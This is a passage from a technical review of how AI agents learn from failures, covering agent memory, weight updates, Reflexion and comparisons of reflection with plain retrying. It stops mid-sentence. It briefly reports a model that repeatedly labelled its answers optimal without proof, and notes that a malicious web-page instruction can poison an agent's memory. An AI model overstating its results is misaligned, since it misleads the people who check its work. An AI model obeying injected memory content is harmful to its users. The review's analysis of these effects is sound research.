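# How AI agents learn from their failures and near-misses

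## What does it mean for an agent to learn from its failures?

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly acting and reading the result until the task ends. Most agents today combine a large language model with tools it can call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a calendar. An agent learns from failure when something that went wrong in one task changes what the agent does later.

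Most agents don't learn from their failures. Their developers write the instructions, pick the tools and train the model, and *EvoTest* (2025) points out that this configuration doesn't change after release. The agent can therefore repeat the same mistake. Researchers have proposed many ways to change this, but they often use one word for several things, or several words for one thing, so this section starts by defining the terms.

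### The loop, and a booking that fails

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a meeting room for 14 October. The agent calls the booking system's API, the set of commands it accepts from other programs, and gives the date as "14 October". The system requires dates in the form 2026-10-14, so it rejects the call and returns an error message. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) lists human-style dates among the errors that small language models make with tools.

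The agent got there through a loop. At each step the model receives a context: its instructions, the goal, and a transcript of what it has done and seen so far. It writes an action, the environment (here the booking system) carries the action out and returns an observation, and the surrounding software appends both to the transcript. In Gumaan's notation,

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

where $C_t$ is the context at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $o_t$ the observation, and $\oplus$ means "append". Nearly all agent frameworks work this way, following ReAct, a 2022 method that interleaves written reasoning with actions. The instructions printed in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) are typical: the model writes one tool call, stops, and waits for the result before it decides on the next.

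An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on its context. With a language model, this rule is a probability distribution, so the same context can lead to a different action each time. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) treats both the model and the text it reads as parts of the policy. There are therefore two ways to change how the agent behaves. Developers can train the model further, which alters its parameters (a weight update), or someone can change the text it reads.

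A run is one attempt at a task, including all the agent's actions and observations. Researchers also call it a trajectory, an episode or a rollout. The outcome signal is the information the agent receives about how the run went. In the booking case, it is an error message that names the date field, which is about as informative as a signal can be. Other environments return only the word "failed", or a score, or a verdict from another language model, which may be wrong.

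### From an error message to a lesson

After a run ends, a model can read it back and state what went wrong or what to do differently. This step is called reflection, and the model that reflects is often the same one that acted. A run can fail even when the agent made no mistake, so reflection has to separate the agent's decisions from bad luck. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) defines a failure cause as a decision that the agent made or did not make, so "wrote the date without checking the documentation" counts as a cause but "the server returned an error" does not. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) similarly bars the reflecting model from writing a failure lesson merely because a sensible action met an unhelpful response. If the booking system was down for maintenance, for example, the agent should not conclude that its date was wrong. The paper's set-up also lets one run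 yield both good and bad examples whatever its outcome, since a failed booking may still include a good search for free rooms.

Records and lessons can then go into the agent's memory. A record is an account of what happened in a run, including the outcome. A lesson is a rule or piece of advice that a model has inferred from one or more records. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) keeps the two strictly separate, and its records contain the task, actions, observations and result, but no inferred rules. For the room booking, the record would contain the rejected call and the error message, and the lesson might be "write dates as YYYY-MM-DD in this booking system".

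The lesson is shorter and easier to use, but it is also a guess, in this case from a single run. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives an example with more evidence, in which a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the agent stores the rule that this user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. An agent that holds both lessons has to know that one concerns a person and the other an API, which the wording of the lessons doesn't make very clear. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, mark the difference in evidence by separating a reflection on one run from a rule that a model abstracts from many similar runs.

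### Where yesterday's failure can act

The next day the agent gets a similar task that uses the same API, for another room on 3 November. The previous day's failure can affect the new API call in three places.

A past failure can change what the agent notices. Before making a booking, the agent might look at the date field more carefully, open the documentation, or receive a reminder from a separate component that watches the run. Timing is difficult because a warning given at the start may have little effect by the time the agent makes the booking, forty steps into planning a conference. Many systems query their memory only once per turn. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) proposes reading and writing memory at every step of the agent's reasoning instead. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) examines when remembered information should come back during a run.

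Learning from a failure can change what the agent remembers. The agent stores a record of the failure or a lesson from it, and a retrieval step copies that into the context when a later task is similar. The model itself stays the same. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) say that an advantage of *Reflexion*, an early method that stores written reflections, is that nobody has to fine-tune the model and people can read what the agent has stored. Du warns that one bad entry can do damage for many steps, because the agent's decisions determine what gets into memory and the memory shapes its next decisions. A stored lesson also helps only if it reaches the context before the call, so remembering and noticing are hard to separate in practice.

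Alternatively, developers can train the model on the failure. They might pair the rejected call with the corrected one and update the weights so that the model prefers the correction. *DeLoop* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents that get stuck in loops, pairing a repeated action with a later, more useful one and training on the preference. After such training, the agent would write 2026-11-03 without a note in its context. But if the booking system changed its format, developers could not undo the lesson by deleting a note.

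### Correction, retry and transfer

"The agent learned from its mistake" can describe three different events, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

Correction happens inside a run and doesn't have to outlast it. For example, an agent reads an error message, rewrites the date it sent, and the next call succeeds. Gao and colleagues require a self-evolving agent's updates to persist and change its policy, so a correction that disappears with the transcript would not seem to qualify.

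Nor does correction come for free. Gumaan measured how the probability of writing a failed call changes once the call and its error message stand in the transcript. The quantity of interest, the corrective gain, is

$$G = \log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ is the probability that the policy gives to the failing call before the attempt, and $p_{\text{after}}$ is the probability of that same call once the failure is on the transcript. A positive gain means that the agent has become less likely to repeat itself. The gain came out negative for all six models that Gumaan tested. In a simulated office with twelve tools, with four candidate calls to choose from, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When the models simply wrote their most probable text, they reproduced the failed call word for word in 19% of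 cases, against none before the failure.

The reason seems to be that the model copies the failed call. Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that gave no hint of success or failure, and from this comparison attributed 83% of the effect to the mere presence of the failed call in the context. Replacing the call with a short description of what was wrong with it removed 76% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not help. Deleting the failure and starting again from a clean context led to the most repetition, because a model given the same context tends to take the same action.

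These models are very small, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and their results varied widely around the average. The smallest repeated the call verbatim in 43% of cases, while two of the six never did. Within a model family, the effect weakened with size, but Gumaan makes no claim about whether it disappears or at what size. Larger models do get stuck, though. *DeLoop* looked at six Qwen3 and Gemini models and found that 59.5% of runs failed when the agent repeated an action and got the same observation, compared with 33.4% of runs where this didn't happen. Hard tasks may explain some of that gap, since they could cause both the loops and the failures.

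A retry is a new run at the same task. The agent fails to book room B2 for 14 October, someone resets the environment, and the agent tries again with its notes from the first attempt. Shinn and colleagues ran their agents this way. In *DAEDALUS* (2026), a model rewrites the notes after every attempt. It keeps the lessons that still look correct, refines those that need it, drops any that the latest attempt proved wrong, and adds new ones. Retrying is a generous test of learning, because a note such as "B2 is taken on the 14th, C1 is free" would nearly solve the second attempt but be useless a week later. It also assumes that someone can reset the environment, which is true for a benchmark but less often for a payment or a sent email.

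Transfer means doing better on a different task because of what happened on an earlier one. It is the only kind of learning that is of much use to a user who never asks the same thing twice. The 3 November booking is an easy case. A train booking through another company's API is a harder one, where the date lesson might help, do nothing, or cause a new error. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) distinguishes methods that improve on a single problem from methods that carry experience over to new ones, and *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly separates adapting during a task from learning across tasks. The retry doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is a new attempt at the same problem.

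Lessons are harder to transfer the more the new tasks or conditions differ from those the agent learned from. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. It can occur even when the task stays the same. For example, if the owner of a booking system changes the accepted date format, what the agent learned about the old format is no longer correct, even though the user's request looks the same.

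### How the field got here

The idea of learning from error is much older than language models. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike concluded from experiments with cats that an animal becomes less likely to repeat a response that is followed by discomfort, according to *Of Mice, Men, and Machines* from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. In 1947 Alan Turing said that "what we want is a machine that can learn from experience". Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, told Communications of the ACM that he likes to cite this line. In 1951 Marvin Minsky built a maze-solving machine that learned by trial and error, though only slightly. The radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity uses Minsky's machine to explain a lasting problem in the field: if a computer wins at chess after fifty moves, which of the moves won the game? Finding the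 steps that caused an outcome is called credit assignment, and it applies to failures as well as successes. In 1996 *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, surveyed what was by then a whole discipline built around agents that learn behaviour through trial and error in a changing environment.

Reinforcement learning usually needs many trials, and each round of training a large language model is expensive. In 2023, Shinn and colleagues gave this as their reason for having the model write reflections on its failures rather than retraining it. Two other systems from that year were Generative Agents, a simulated town whose 25 characters stored observations and reflected on them, and Voyager, a Minecraft agent with a growing library of skills. Du traces the development from these systems to a wave of work in 2025 and 2026, including new benchmarks that test memory and action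 together and systems that use reinforcement learning to decide what to store and discard. Much of this newest work is in preprints that nobody has yet replicated.

### Where researchers test these agents

Four test environments come up again and again. All of them are simulations in which a program checks the result.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) sets household chores in text, such as finding an apple, washing it and putting it in the fridge. It has 140 test tasks in rooms familiar from training and 134 in new rooms. A failed action returns only "Nothing happens", and Shridhar and colleagues noticed that an agent with no randomness then tends to try the same action again.

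*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) has 30 kinds of elementary-school science task, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It scores each run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for intermediate steps.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping requests. The reward runs from 0 to 1, depending on how many of the requested attributes and options the purchase has and whether its price fits the request. A product of the wrong type lowers the reward, and only a reward of 1 counts as success.

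AppWorld is the closest of the four to the room booking. The agent writes code against 457 APIs from nine everyday apps, including email, payments and shopping. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) counts a task as solved only if all of its checks pass. Of the 750 tasks, 168 form the normal test set and another 417 form a challenge set, which requires apps that never appear in the training tasks, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025). So *ProST* (2025) treats the normal set as in-distribution and the challenge set as out-of-distribution. A lesson about one app's date format may be useless or wrong in the challenge set.

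## How does such an agent differ from one with a fixed policy?

After the failed booking for 14 October, the agent can start the next day with no trace of the failure, a note about it, or slightly different weights. A short formula describes each case.

If nothing carries over, the agent has a fixed policy:

$$a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)$$

The next action is $a$, and $h$ is the history of the current run, meaning its instructions, goal and transcript. The policy is $\pi$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, or weights. The vertical bar means "given", the dot stands for every action the agent could take, and $\sim$ means "drawn from".

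The history grows during a run, so a fixed-policy agent can still fix a date after it reads an error message. When the run ends, the software discards the history. The 3 November booking then starts with the same $\theta$ and a fresh $h$, so the agent is just as likely to get the date wrong as it would have been without the first failure.

An agent with memory has one more input:

$$a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, m_k), \qquad m_{k+1} = U(m_k, \text{run}_k, \text{outcome}_k)$$

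Here $k$ is the task number and $m_k$ is the content of the memory when task $k$ begins. The update rule $U$ takes the old memory, the latest run and its outcome, and returns the new memory. If the memory was empty before the first booking, $m_2$ might contain only the line "write dates as YYYY-MM-DD in this booking system". The weights $\theta$ have no subscript because they stay the same. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) uses similar notation and says that memory affects behaviour through what the agent retrieves rather than through updates to $\theta$.

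Training changes the weights instead:

$$a \sim \pi_{\theta_k}(\cdot \mid h), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \Delta_k$$

The update $\Delta_k$ lists a small change for each weight that training adjusts. Developers usually compute it from many runs at once, so $k$ here counts rounds of training rather than single tasks. An agent can also update both $\theta_k$ and $m_k$, with both in the same formula.

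### The parts of an agent with memory

The formula for memory hides most of the design work. Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, split such an agent into a base model $F$, an update rule $U$, a retrieval step $R$ and a step $C$ that builds the context. With letters matched to the formulas above, each task goes like this:

$$r_k = R(m_k, x_k), \quad c_k = C(x_k, r_k), \quad y_k = F(c_k), \quad m_{k+1} = U(m_k, e_k)$$

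The agent receives a task $x_k$ and searches its memory for relevant entries $r_k$. It arranges the task and the entries into a context $c_k$, and the model uses this context to produce the output $y_k$. The agent then makes a new entry $e_k$ from the task, the output and the feedback, and updates the memory. Wei and colleagues used this scheme to compare more than ten memory designs on the same tasks.

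The designs differ in every part. The simplest $U$ appends each new entry to the store. Others summarise old entries, or replace them once the store is full. $R$ is often a similarity search. It would easily find the date note if the next request were for another meeting room, but might miss it if the request were worded differently. $R$ can run once at the start of a task or again at every step. $C$ can paste in whole runs, pick out a few items, or merge them into a short summary. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, $C$ also does the inferring. A model writes guidance for the current task from stored records, and the agent discards the guidance afterwards. Wei and colleagues' own agent, ReMem, can also stop mid-task to prune or reorganise its memory.

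When an agent with a memory repeats a mistake, $U$ may never have stored the error, $R$ may have failed to find it, $C$ may have cut it from the summary, or $F$ may have received the note and still output "3 November".

### Is a frozen model with a memory still a fixed policy?

The model in a memory agent stays the same, and $U$, $R$ and $C$ usually do too, because developers wrote them before release. Given the same history and memory, the agent would choose each action with the same probability in a year as it does today. One can therefore object that it is still a fixed mapping, just with a larger input.

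*Memento-Skills* (2026) deliberately combines the current situation $s_t$ and the memory $M_t$ into a single state, $x_t = (s_t, M_t)$. If the state included only the situation, two agents in the same state could behave differently because their notes differed. With the memory included, the present state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. This is the Markov property, which much of reinforcement learning theory assumes.

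In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define an agent as a function from everything that has happened to it to a probability distribution over its next action. On this definition, they write, "there is no real distinction between an agent and a policy". They prove that any agent can be described as switching between simpler behaviours in response to experience, and that there are infinitely many sets of simpler behaviours to choose from. They call such a set a basis and treat the switching as the mark of learning, so whether an agent counts as one that never stops learning depends on the basis. For example, a frozen model with a memory makes no switches if the basis is every possible setting of the weights, but if the basis is the same model with every possible set of notes, the agent switches whenever a note changes what it does.

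Abel and colleagues discuss the worry that this might make the word "learning" meaningless. They conjecture that any definition of learning needs some arbitrary reference point of this kind. They argue that in practice, the designer's choice of architecture and the available computing power greatly narrow the options.

The objection is mathematically correct, but it also applies to an agent that trains after every failure. If the state includes $\theta_k$, that agent is a fixed mapping too, because its training algorithm stays the same between failures. If being a fixed mapping means that memory agents don't learn, then no other agent learns either.

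A network can also learn while its weights are frozen. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a hidden state, a set of numbers that changes with each input. The network received its observations, its past actions and the rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights slowly over many tasks. The network then got several attempts at each new task with its weights frozen, and it kept its hidden state from one attempt to the next, so anything it learned about the task had to be in that state. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state.

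One of the tests used slot machines with unknown payout rates. With ten machines and 100 pulls, the network collected 83.5 rewards on average, compared with 49.9 for random pulls and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method that mathematicians designed for this problem. On the hardest setting, 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. In small mazes, the network's successful routes averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second, although it sometimes failed to retain the target's location and explored again.

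A fixed mapping can therefore contain a learning procedure. But Duan and colleagues trained their network to use its internal state on just this kind of task. A language model that receives a note about date formats may never have been trained to use notes from its own failures, so it may not use them well. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, accept that context can in principle work as part of a learning rule, but they consider it an open question whether a finite context window is enough for credit assignment and exploration once an agent is deployed.

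The practical difference is easy to test by giving the agent the same task, with a fresh transcript, before and after a failure. A fixed-policy agent has the same probability of taking each action both times, while a memory agent may not. When developers test a fixed-policy agent before release, users get the agent that was tested. But two copies of a memory agent released with the same weights can behave differently after a month with different customers.

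Behdin and colleagues consider the argument that fixed policies are safer because developers can test them exhaustively and list their failure modes in advance. They reply that the world will change after testing, as outside conditions shift, the agent's own actions alter its environment, people revise its goals, and unforeseen situations come up. I think they go too far in concluding that fixed policies are not a viably safer alternative, since an agent that changes by itself can also drift away from the behavior that developers tested.

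### Notes or weights?

In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) make a narrower complaint than the one about fixed mappings. They accept that an agent with a memory can improve a great deal. But its weights stay the same after any number of sessions ($\theta_t = \theta_0$), so the improvement disappears if the notes are removed. They compare the agent to a person who writes lessons in a diary and benefits from them only when they consult it. How much this matters depends on how often the right note is missing and on what a weight update would offer instead.

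Notes work faster than weight updates because a note can take effect on the next task, after a single failure. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day, has some of the quickest weight updates in commercial use. According to Behdin and colleagues, releasing a model and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas most providers of language models release a new one every few months.

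Training uses resources up front, while notes use them mainly when the agent reads them on each task. *Memento* (2025) reports that training takes considerable computing power and data, and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Notes take little effort to write, but reading them adds computing to every task. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues found that the computing needed to run their agent grew roughly in line with the number of past runs it retrieved, so they settled on two runs rather than four. Training can also be done on modest hardware. They trained each of their models, which had 4 to 8 billion parameters, on a single graphics processor.

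Capacity is harder to compare. A store of notes can grow indefinitely, but only what fits into the context can affect an action. Xu and colleagues also argue that notes are an inefficient way to learn rules about combinations. Suppose there are $N$ possible pairs of concepts, the memory holds the correct answers for $n$ of them, and the frozen model gets at most a fraction $\bar\alpha$ of the remaining pairs right. Its accuracy is then at most

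$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\bar\alpha$$

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If a frozen model gets half of the unfamiliar pairs right, it needs 3,960 stored answers to reach 90% accuracy. A model that learns the underlying rule by training may need far fewer examples, because the number depends on the complexity of the rule rather than the number of pairs. The size of this advantage depends on $\bar\alpha$, the share of unfamiliar pairs the frozen model gets right. If the frozen model can work out the rule from a few examples in its context, or if someone writes the rule down for it, the advantage disappears. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they have not tested the claimed advantage on frontier models with equal computing budgets.

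Notes are much easier to inspect than weights because people can read them. They are also easier to undo, but *More Memory, Worse Agents* points out that deleting a bad lesson leaves behind the runs the agent carried out under its influence and any later lessons a model drew from those runs. To undo a change to the weights, developers can go back to an earlier copy of the model, but they lose everything else it has learned since. Xu and colleagues also warn that if an agent saves text automatically, a malicious instruction on one web page can end up in its memory and affect later sessions.

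Whether training a model or giving it retrieved runs works better seems to depend on the task. Ferraz and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on some kinds of household chore in ALFWorld, then tested it on those kinds and on new ones. Training alone gave 98.6% success on the familiar kinds and 34.4% on the new ones. The untrained model with two retrieved runs scored 54.8% and 47.5%. Training the model with retrieved runs in its context gave 97.3% and 88.5%, so the best agent overall used both. However, retrieval had an advantage in these tests because the store held expert runs of the new kinds of chore. When it held only runs of the familiar kinds, the untrained model solved 11.5% of the new ones.

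Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, more directly compared training a model's weights with giving it stored lessons, using a simulated robot arm that had to reach a cube. The training data came from a model that retrieved lessons from its own past attempts. Training other models to reproduce both its actions and the lessons raised success by only 1 percentage point over training on the actions alone. Attaching the store of lessons to one of the trained models, without changing its weights, raised success by 34 points. The original model did about as well with the same store and no training.

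Tu's explanation is that training moved only the average correction into the weights, while retrieval supplied the correction for the situation at hand. In the booking example, the average correction would be "write dates as YYYY-MM-DD", but the right format depends on whether the reader is this API or a person who prefers DD/MM/YYYY. The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. Tu's test was too weak to rule out a useful effect of training, the 34-point comparison was exploratory (a pre-registered one gave 23 points), and retrieval's 6-point gain on a harder task could have been chance. Tu also cites a contrary finding by Wu and colleagues (2026), that agents operating graphical interfaces did better when facts and procedures were in context but lessons were in the weights.

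### Two tools, and when learning pays

An agent has to decide when to learn from a failure, however it stores its lessons. Suppose an agent can do each task with tool A, which succeeds 90% of the time, or tool B, which succeeds 60% of the time. After 100 tasks, something breaks and A's success rate drops to 20%. The agent has 100 more tasks to do, and nobody tells it about the change.

A fixed policy that always uses A gets 90 successes and then 20, for a total of 110.

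Now suppose the agent abandons A for good after one failure. On average, A's first failure comes on the tenth task, after 9 successes. The agent does the other 90 tasks of the first hundred with B and gets 54 successes. It gets another 60 with B in the second hundred, for a total of 123. This is better than the fixed policy, but only 3 successes better than using B from the start.

A more patient agent abandons A after three failures in a row. While A works, three given uses all fail with probability $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. The agent gives up on A by mistake during the first hundred tasks in about 8.5% of runs. Averaged over all runs, this reduces its successes by 1.3, to about 89. After A breaks, the agent takes just under five tasks on average to see three failures in a row. Each extra use of A means 0.4 fewer successes on average, so the agent gets about 58 in the second hundred.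 The total is 147, close to the 150 it would get by switching at exactly the right moment.

Then someone repairs A, and it succeeds 90% of the time again for another 100 tasks. The agents that abandoned it never find out.

| Rule | Tasks 1–100 | Tasks 101–200 (A broken) | Tasks 201–300 (A repaired) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use A | 90 | 20 | 90 | 200 |
| Abandon A after one failure | 63 | 60 | 60 | 183 |
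| Abandon A after three failures in a row | 89 | 58 | 60 | 207 |
| Switch at exactly the right moments | 90 | 60 | 90 | 240 |

Once A is repaired, the patient agent loses 30 successes per hundred tasks by permanently avoiding it. Its lead over the fixed policy shrinks from 37 to 7 over the first hundred tasks and disappears after about 123. An agent that never uses A also can't collect evidence that it works again. Trying A on every tenth task would lose about 4 successes per hundred while the tool is broken, and would usually give the agent its first sign of the repair within ten tasks or so. The agent should not rely too much on a single success, because the broken tool still works one time in five.

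*More Memory, Worse Agents* builds both precautions into an agent that chooses how to use its past runs, such as by reading them directly or turning them into warnings. When choosing, the agent gives less weight to older results and adds a bonus for options it has seldom tried on similar tasks.

Learning helps in this example because A breaks. If A had kept working for all 200 tasks, the fixed policy would have had 180 successes, the patient agent about 175 and the hasty one 123. The two learning agents would have done worse because they mistook chance failures for a change in A. In some environments there is no change to detect. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a checkers program that has provably solved the game and can gain nothing by learning more.

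Abel and colleagues ran a small experiment in which agents moved around a grid. At each step, there was a 0.001 chance that the grid's walls and rewards would switch to another of ten versions. One agent kept adjusting its estimates by the same proportion after every new result. Another, as is common in reinforcement learning, made smaller and smaller adjustments until it stopped learning. It earned less reward on average than the first.

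No single number of failures is the right threshold for deciding that a tool has broken. Three failures in a row happen by chance about once in 1,110 uses of a tool that succeeds 90% of the time, but about once in 24 uses of one that succeeds 60% of the time. Three straight failures are therefore strong evidence that the first tool has broken, but very weak evidence that the second has. An agent that stores only its failures can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't know how often each tool succeeds.

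## Does reflecting on a failure help on the next attempt at the same task?

Reflecting on a failure often helps on the next attempt, but less than early results suggested. Some of the improvement comes from simply trying again, and some from using a test or grader to show the agent that it failed.

### How Reflexion works

In *Reflexion*, the best-known method of this kind, Shinn and colleagues gave an agent three parts. An actor carries out the task. An evaluator scores the finished run using a language model, a set of tests or a simple rule. If the run failed, a self-reflection model reads the run, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a short account of what to do differently. The software stores this reflection, resets the environment and starts the actor again with the stored reflections in its context. It usually keeps only one to three reflections so that they fit in the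 model's context.

In one of their examples, an ALFWorld agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent finds a mug on a desk that also has a lamp, takes the mug, looks for a lamp elsewhere, and fails. In its reflection, it concludes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug and notes that the lamp is on desk 1. On the next attempt, it goes straight to desk 1 and succeeds. The useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location, since the order can't have mattered much when both objects were on the same desk.

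The results were impressive for 2023. In ALFWorld, a simple rule made the agent reflect whenever it kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions. It completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts, 22 percentage points ahead of an agent that didn't reflect. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a GPT-4 agent with a search tool went from 39 correct answers to 51. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Reflexion reached 91%, compared with the previous record of 80% by GPT-4 alone.

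Reflexion did less well on two other benchmarks. On WebShop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections weren't helpful. They concluded that Reflexion can't solve tasks that need very varied exploration. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below GPT-4's 80.1%. In programming tasks, the agent tested each program with tests it had written itself, and it stopped revising and submitted the program once those tests passed. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

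### What does the reflection itself add?

A second attempt with a reflection differs from the first in several ways at once. The agent gets another try, it knows that the first one failed, it may be able to see its earlier run, and it has the reflection. Another try is worth a lot by itself. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$, and its attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts is

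$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

An agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in four attempts 76% of the time, even if it learned nothing. In practice, retrying helps less than this because the agent cannot do some tasks however often it tries.

The ALFWorld comparison controls for the benefit of extra attempts, because the agent without reflections also got a fresh start whenever the rule was triggered. That agent stopped improving after six or seven attempts. The HumanEval comparison doesn't control for this benefit, because GPT-4 scored 80% by writing only one program per problem.

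Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of their agent to see what each contributed. On HotPotQA, adding a reflection raised the score by 8 percentage points more than letting the agent see its most recent run. On the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust, the model solved 60% on its own, 60% with tests but no reflections, and 68% with both. With reflections but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already correct and kept making harmful edits. This suggests that the agent needs both reflection and tests to improve, but the gain from 60% to 68% is only four problems.

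Later studies compared reflection with plain retrying more carefully. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave every method the same first attempt and up to five more. It used 100 WebShop requests and 640 cases from MiniWoB, a collection of short tasks on simple web pages. The table shows the percentage of cases each agent solved within six attempts.

| Model | MiniWoB, plain retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, plain retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
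|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39 | 55 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50 | 46 |

Reflexion did better than plain retrying with two models and worse with the third. With GPT-5.4 nano, the gain on WebShop was 16 points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 25, so reflection seems to work with that model on the benchmark where it originally failed. Two newer memory methods, which Bai and colleagues adapted to this setting, did better than plain retrying in some cases and worse in others. All the methods got the same number of attempts, but the ones that write reflections use extra model calls, which the comparison doesn't account for.

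Bai and colleagues then returned to ALFWorld and HotPotQA with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. After each failure, they either showed the agent its reflections or withheld them. On ALFWorld, the agent solved 76.1% of tasks within six attempts when it always saw its reflections and 74.6% when it never did, a gap of 1.5 points compared with the original 22. On HotPotQA, the agent did 1 or 2 points better with reflections on the second to fourth attempts, but after the fifth it had solved 49% of questions with them and 50% without. Shinn and colleagues had reported that their agents without reflections never solved a HotPotQA question on a later attempt after failing it on the first. In Bai and colleagues' test, the agent without reflections later solved 14 of the 64 questions it had first failed. The two studies used different models and numbers of attempts, so this isn't an exact replication.

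Reflections changed what the agent did. In some ALFWorld runs, Bai and colleagues showed the agent its reflections only some of the time. The agent exactly repeated its earlier actions in about 11% of attempts when it saw its reflections and 38% when it didn't. No exact repeat succeeded, but most changed attempts failed too. Reflections can also make an agent stick with a wrong diagnosis. In one WebShop case, the agent with reflections failed all six attempts, while the agent without them tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt.

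Agents always shown reflections also solved 15 ALFWorld tasks that agents never shown them missed, but missed 13 that the others solved. Because the two kinds of agent solved different tasks, Bai and colleagues built a scheduler in which a language model divides the remaining attempts among several approaches. It beat plain retrying in all six settings in the table, by 1.6 to 17 points, although the two gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance.

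### Does it help to see the failed attempt?

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the ingredients further, using small coding models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. When a model failed one of 378 Python problems, it got up to eight retries in one of four conditions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| What the model sees on a retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
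| No retry | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Only the original problem | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Its failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Giving the smallest model the test output seems to help by 12.2 points when compared with no retry, but the model scored 6.1 points lower than with plain retrying. The test output did not reliably do better than the bare notice at any model size. Reflection's best result was with the 7B model, which solved about three more problems than with plain retrying but generated 2.5 times as much text.

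Verma attributes the penalty to models anchoring on their failed programs. When the models could see the failed program, 33–68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% when they couldn't. This fits Gumaan's finding that small models copy a failed call from their context. Asking for a diagnosis weakened the anchoring but didn't remove it. Verma found the same penalty in a second family of models. The penalty shrank as the models' first attempts got better, which makes sense because copying a better attempt does less harm.

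Larger models on harder tasks gave a different result. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 12 current models to write programs for problems such as packing and scheduling, using a prescribed method. The programs had to run and give a valid answer within 1% of the best possible one, and a language-model judge checked the code to see whether it used the method. Of 972 first attempts, 119 failed. On the next attempt, the models solved 94 of these when given a reflection and the old code, and 67 when starting from scratch. By the tenth attempt the totals were 117 and 110, so reflection mostly reduced the number of attempts needed.

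The benefit of reflection depended heavily on what the feedback contained. When the judge rejected the method, the feedback included the reason, and the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When an answer was too far from the best one, the feedback was only that the answer had missed the target, and the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 25 of 64 cases. Much of reflection's lead came from one model, Claude Sonnet 5, which repeatedly labelled its answers optimal without proving it. If these labels had been accepted, the lead on the second attempt would have fallen from 27 problems to 8.

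The agents that started from scratch never saw the judge's explanation, so this comparison doesn't show how much reflecting contributed. They might have done nearly as well if the explanation had been added to the original task. Cheng and colleagues also note that they did not separate the effect of the advice from the effect of seeing the old code. Based on the three studies, reflection most likely helps a capable model when the feedback identifies the mistake, and helps much less, or does harm, when a weak model has little more than its own failed attempt to go on.

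### Can a model correct itself if nobody tells it that it failed?

All these comparisons give the agent something that it often lacks in practice, a verdict after every attempt. The verdict tells the agent when to try again and, just as importantly, when to stop. Suppose a model answers a set of questions and then reviews all of its answers. Its accuracy changes according to

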